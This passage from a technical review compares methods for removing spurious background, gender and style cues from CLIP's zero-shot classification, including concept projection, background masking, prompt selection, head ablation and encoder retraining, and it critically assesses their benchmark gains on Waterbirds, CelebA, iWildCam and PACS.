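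| Accuracy or recall (%) | Original | Rebuilt from 50 concepts | Spurious concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 38.1 | 39.0 | 60.7 |
| Waterbirds, average | 84.8 | 85.5 | 89.6 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.23 | 3.83 | 18.8 |
| iWildCam, recall averaged over species | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| CelebA, worst group | 74.2 | 74.9 | 75.1 |

On Waterbirds, the control shows that removing the background concepts, not rebuilding the vectors, produced nearly all of the 22.6-point gain. But part of the improvement may have nothing to do with misleading backgrounds. Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 Waterbirds images, which is the size of the training set, where only 240 birds are on mismatched backgrounds. If they measured accuracy on those 4,795 images, correcting every error on the mismatched birds could have raised average accuracy by at most 3.1 points, but it rose by 4.8. Removing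 the background concepts would then also have helped CLIP with birds on matching backgrounds, which a shortcut can't explain but a general shift towards the more common class, "landbird", could.

The threefold rise in accuracy on iWildCam is even less convincing. The dataset has 182 classes, so a model that gave the same answer for every photograph would have an average recall of about 0.55% across classes. CLIP's average recall after the removal was 0.6%. Its predictions had probably moved towards one or a few common classes, which would raise accuracy even if CLIP recognised animals no better. On CelebA, removing the glasses concepts raised the score of the rebuilt vectors by only 0.2 points.

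### Masking the scene

Editing the picture avoids having to find the cue among CLIP's vectors. In *SegDebias*, Wu and Cai (2025) use a segmentation model to outline the bird, then adjust the pixels outside the outline until the background's similarities to the two class texts differ by less than 0.001. They then paste the bird back and classify the result. The user has to name the object to keep but doesn't need to know which cue is misleading.

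Wu and Cai first cut out the bird and measured which class CLIP's scores favoured for the rest of the picture. Across 1,500 images, these results correlated with those for the full picture. A scene effect would produce this correlation, but the bird-shaped hole could also give CLIP some information about the species.

With OpenAI's ViT-L/14, they compared several ways of replacing the background.

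| Background given to CLIP | Worst group (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3 | 84.4 |
| Masked, leaving only the bird | 56.5 | 88.9 |
| Filled with noise | 33.9 | 60.2 |
| Random noisy background | 64.3 | 86.2 |
| Adjusted to favour neither class | 71.6 | 88.2 |

Removing the background entirely raised worst-group accuracy by only 11.2 points and left a gap of 32.4 points between average and worst-group accuracy. This suggests that much of CLIP's failure on Waterbirds has causes other than the background. Some birds may be hard to recognise, or CLIP may be biased towards one class name regardless of the image.

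The other rows also show that a replacement background is not automatically neutral. Neither noisy background contains a landscape, yet worst-group accuracy was 33.9% with one and 64.3% with the other. The full method does best, perhaps because its adjusted background cancels any general preference for one class as well as the effect of the scene. This makes it a good correction for Waterbirds but a poor measure of how much the scene mattered.

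Rubinstein and colleagues reached 96.0% with grey backgrounds, but they used the true label to choose the object, which makes a two-class task far easier. Wu and Cai's masked pictures probably better show how CLIP classifies without a scene, unless the mask itself biases CLIP towards one class.

In smaller models, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 36.4% in ViT-B/16 and from 41.5% to 50.2% in ViT-B/32, but lowered average accuracy by 5 and 8 points respectively. The approach also doesn't extend easily to other cues, because a mask can separate a bird from a lake but not a lemon from its colour or a sketched dog from the pencil lines.

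### Choosing a different prompt

A prompt changes d and so can reduce the effect of a cue without altering the image vector. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, choose a separate template for each image from a set of 80. For each template, they compute the similarity between the image and every class text, and take the difference between the highest and the lowest:

separation = maxᵢ cos(M, tᵢ) − minᵢ cos(M, tᵢ)

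where tᵢ is the text vector of class i. The template with the largest separation determines the answer. The method needs no labels and no knowledge of the cue.

With two classes, the separation is the absolute value of the margin. Suppose one template gives a waterbird on land a margin of +0.010 and another gives it −0.030. The method would pick the second and misclassify the bird. Ye and colleagues argue that a biased prompt brings the class scores close together, so a large separation indicates less bias. However, their proof assumes that bias makes the true class very unlikely, which would produce a large separation. The theory therefore doesn't support the method, although they found on CelebA that templates with a larger separation tended to have higher worst-group accuracy.

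The next table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over three OpenAI models and two similar ones, ALIGN and AltCLIP. On CelebA, the cue is now the person's gender.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 36.7 | 75.3 |
| One template chosen at random | 40.1 | 74.9 |
| All 80 templates averaged | 36.2 | 73.2 |
| RoboShot | 41.5 | 79.5 |
| Template with the largest separation | 44.9 | 80.6 |

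On Waterbirds, a random template accounts for 3.4 of the 8.2 points gained. With ViT-L/14 it accounts for 12.0 of 20.2 points, so most of that improvement comes from replacing the baseline prompt. On CelebA, random templates don't help, so the gain there is better evidence for the selection rule.

Different baselines also make the methods hard to compare between papers. Ye and colleagues report 27.6% for the unaltered ViT-L/14, while Wu and Cai report 45.3% for what appears to be the same model. Prompt selection raises Ye and colleagues' figure to 47.8%, only slightly above Wu and Cai's baseline. RoboShot is less reliable in this comparison than in the earlier one. It raised worst-group accuracy in three models but lowered it from 41.0% to 27.6% in a convolutional CLIP and from 50.0% to 38.3% in ALIGN. Average accuracy over the five models fell from 84.1% to 71.4%.

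### What each method has to know

The methods require different kinds of information, which matters because a user often doesn't know in advance which cue will mislead CLIP.

| Method | Labelled images | Knowledge of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Text projection | None | The user names it |
| RoboShot | None | A language model guesses it |
| Statistical concept removal | None, only unlabelled images | The user names it in text descriptions |
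| *SegDebias* | None | None, but the user names the object |
| *SAGE* | None | None |
| Locate-Then-Correct | Bird and background labels, or CLIP's guesses at them | The user names it |
| JTT, as Yeo and colleagues ran it | Bird labels for training, background labels for validation | CLIP predicts the background of each training image |
| Contrastive adapter | Bird labels for training, background labels for validation | The background labels identify it |

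Trained methods do best on Waterbirds, but their classification is no longer zero-shot. They can also learn what a waterbird looks like from thousands of examples, so their advantage doesn't measure how well they remove the background.

### When ablation helps without a known cue

Deleting part of CLIP can improve it even when nobody has identified a cue. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* chose which heads to suppress only by the effect on retrieval, the task of matching images with captions. The 1.2-point gain mentioned earlier is exaggerated because it is the best result from 144 heads tested. But suppressing all the heads whose individual suppression had helped also raised recall on separate test images, from 81.1% to 82.6%.

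The paper then searched for groups of heads to suppress together, typically 30% to 40% of those in the model. After it added 500 ImageNet training images to the search data, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose by about 1 to 1.5 points in three sizes of CLIP. Neither the search nor the test varied place, colour or style independently of the object. The suppressed heads might have carried misleading cues, but they might equally have added noise or information these tasks didn't need.

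The improvement also depended on the type of image. On a varied retrieval benchmark, the share of correct first results rose from 74.8% to about 77.5% for natural images but fell from 17.1% to about 14.5% for other images, such as those of computer code and formulas. Some heads that reduced performance on natural images were evidently useful for the others.

A rise in accuracy after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablation removed a shortcut. Results for all four Waterbirds groups, which Gandelsman and colleagues reported for the place heads, are more informative. The studies of *SAGE*, *SegDebias* and statistical concept removal report only average and worst-group accuracy, which can't rule out a shift in predictions towards one class.

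### Whether removing one concept disturbs others

Directions for different concepts are rarely at right angles, so deleting u usually changes the image's scores for other concepts too. For a concept with direction v, the score changes from ⟨M, v⟩ to ⟨M, v⟩ − ⟨M, u⟩⟨u, v⟩. Suppose the directions for "water" and "webbed feet" have a cosine of 0.3. Deleting "water" from an image with a water score of 0.20 would then lower its score for webbed feet by 0.06, even though the bird has not changed.

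*SwordBench* measures such side effects in CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 (a model trained on images without text). It uses more than a dozen methods to find a direction for each concept from up to 500 images with the concept and 500 without, then deletes that direction with the same formula as RoboShot. It tests cross-concept robustness, which is whether the model can still detect one concept after a different one is deleted, and collateral damage, which is whether the deletion changes accuracy on images that never contained the deleted concept.

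A linear support vector machine, which separates images with and without a concept by the widest possible gap, was best at finding directions that detect a concept and overlap little with others. Deleting these directions still caused collateral damage, often more than deleting directions from sparse autoencoders. A direction that detects a cue accurately therefore may not be safe to delete. The geometry is the same in zero-shot classification, where d comes from text, but the amount of damage may differ because the benchmark measures accuracy with small classifiers trained on the image vectors.

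### Training the encoder to ignore the background

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* retrains the image encoder instead of correcting each vector afterwards. The method relies on the observation that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of its vectors for the object alone and the background alone. The paper compared the scene vector with this sum for 300,000 composite images. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for versions trained on ImageNet labels.

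These figures probably overstate how additive the parts are. CLIP's image vectors point in broadly similar directions, and three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.7 would score 0.76 on this measure even if none were a sum of the others. But if the parts are roughly additive, a given background shifts the margin by a similar amount for every object, and deleting one direction can remove much of the background's effect.

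The training has two stages. First, the method pastes an object onto many random backgrounds and averages the resulting vectors, so that the backgrounds largely cancel out. The average becomes the object's target, a. It then pastes the object onto new backgrounds and trains the encoder f to minimise

1 − cos(f(picture), a)

so that the object gets nearly the same vector in every scene. A simple classifier on top of the retrained encoder exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, even when every bird in the classifier's training images was on the matching background. The method did better than ordinary training with class labels on the same composites, so exposure to random backgrounds doesn't explain the whole gain.

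This is good evidence that the encoder can represent birds with little influence from the scene. However, the training composites use birds from CUB and backgrounds from Places, the same collections Sagawa and colleagues used to make Waterbirds. The encoder was therefore trained on pasted birds much like those in the test, so the result is weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar images.

### Using the context instead of removing it

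PerceptionCLIP, presented at ICLR 2024, takes the opposite approach. It first has CLIP infer the context of an image, such as the background, and then chooses the class given that context. For a bird in a forest, CLIP chooses between a waterbird on land and a landbird on land, instead of between "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird".

Adding the same words to both texts can change the result because CLIP rescales each text vector to length 1. Without rescaling, if a text vector were the sum of its words' vectors, adding "on land" to both would leave their difference unchanged. "Landbird" already suggests land, so "on land" mostly repeats it, but it adds something new to "waterbird". The same kind of redundancy made "purple lemon" a better match than "yellow lemon" for a picture of a lemon and an eggplant.

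An invented example uses four directions at right angles to each other, one each for waterbird features, landbird features, water scenes and land scenes. Each class name is represented by the sum of its bird direction and its scene direction. The image shows a waterbird on land, and the land direction is 1.5 times as strong in it as the waterbird direction.

| Cosine with the image (invented) | Waterbird | Landbird |
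|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| With "on land" added | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| With "on water" added | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The correct context reverses the error, although the image vector still contains the whole effect of the scene. The wrong context doesn't help, so the approach depends on CLIP recognising the background. It also requires a list of possible contexts, and so some idea of which cues matter. Unlike deletion, it leaves the image vector intact, so it avoids damaging other concepts and can still use a landmark or habitat when that helps to identify the object.

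When conditioning on the scene corrects an error, the scene may have contributed to that error under the original prompts. The new prompts also change the overall balance between classes, as the random templates did for Ye and colleagues, and this could explain the correction instead. A control with an irrelevant phrase of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

### How far gains on Waterbirds carry over

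A high score on Waterbirds' synthetic images doesn't show whether a method will work on real photographs. The clearest example is in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, which tested a variation on its background-invariant training. The variation assigned one arbitrary target to all waterbirds and another to all landbirds, instead of using each object's averaged vector as its target. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on synthetic images but 11.7% on real ones. The encoder had learned to ignore the backgrounds in the composites but had lost most of what it needed for ordinary photographs. The paper reports that the full method does transfer to real images.

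Methods that don't retrain the encoder also transfer poorly from one benchmark to another. RoboShot and text projection both lowered accuracy on CounterAnimal's hard photographs in all three of Yeo and colleagues' models. The results for gender were more mixed. Yeo and colleagues ablated the heads they had selected on generated pictures of workers, then searched real faces for words such as "smart" and "criminal". The ablation nearly halved the gender imbalance in the search results for ViT-B/16, from 31.3 to 16.8 on their scale, but reduced it only from 13.3 to 12.0 for ViT-H/14. Text projection, also carried over unchanged, increased the imbalance for ViT-H/14 to 17.8.

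Removing a cue is unusually likely to help on Waterbirds, because the dataset has one known cue with two values and its test images are designed to make that cue useless. With many classes, as on CounterAnimal, deleting the scene reduces accuracy more. Gains of 20 points on Waterbirds are therefore reasonable evidence that the scene affects those predictions, but a poor guide to how the same edit would change accuracy on a user's own photographs.

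The best evidence on style comes from PACS, a dataset that shows seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In Ye and colleagues' tests, prompt selection raised worst-group accuracy on PACS from 75.5% to 81.9%, averaged over the five models, and overall average accuracy rose from 96.2% to 96.6%. On VLCS, which combines photographs from four collections, worst-group accuracy rose from 23.0% to 33.8%. So prompt selection can help beyond Waterbirds, but Ye and colleagues tested random templates only on Waterbirds and CelebA, which leaves the reason for the gains on PACS and VLCS unclear. The selected prompts may have reduced the effect of style or of the collection, or they may have described the objects better than the baseline prompt did.
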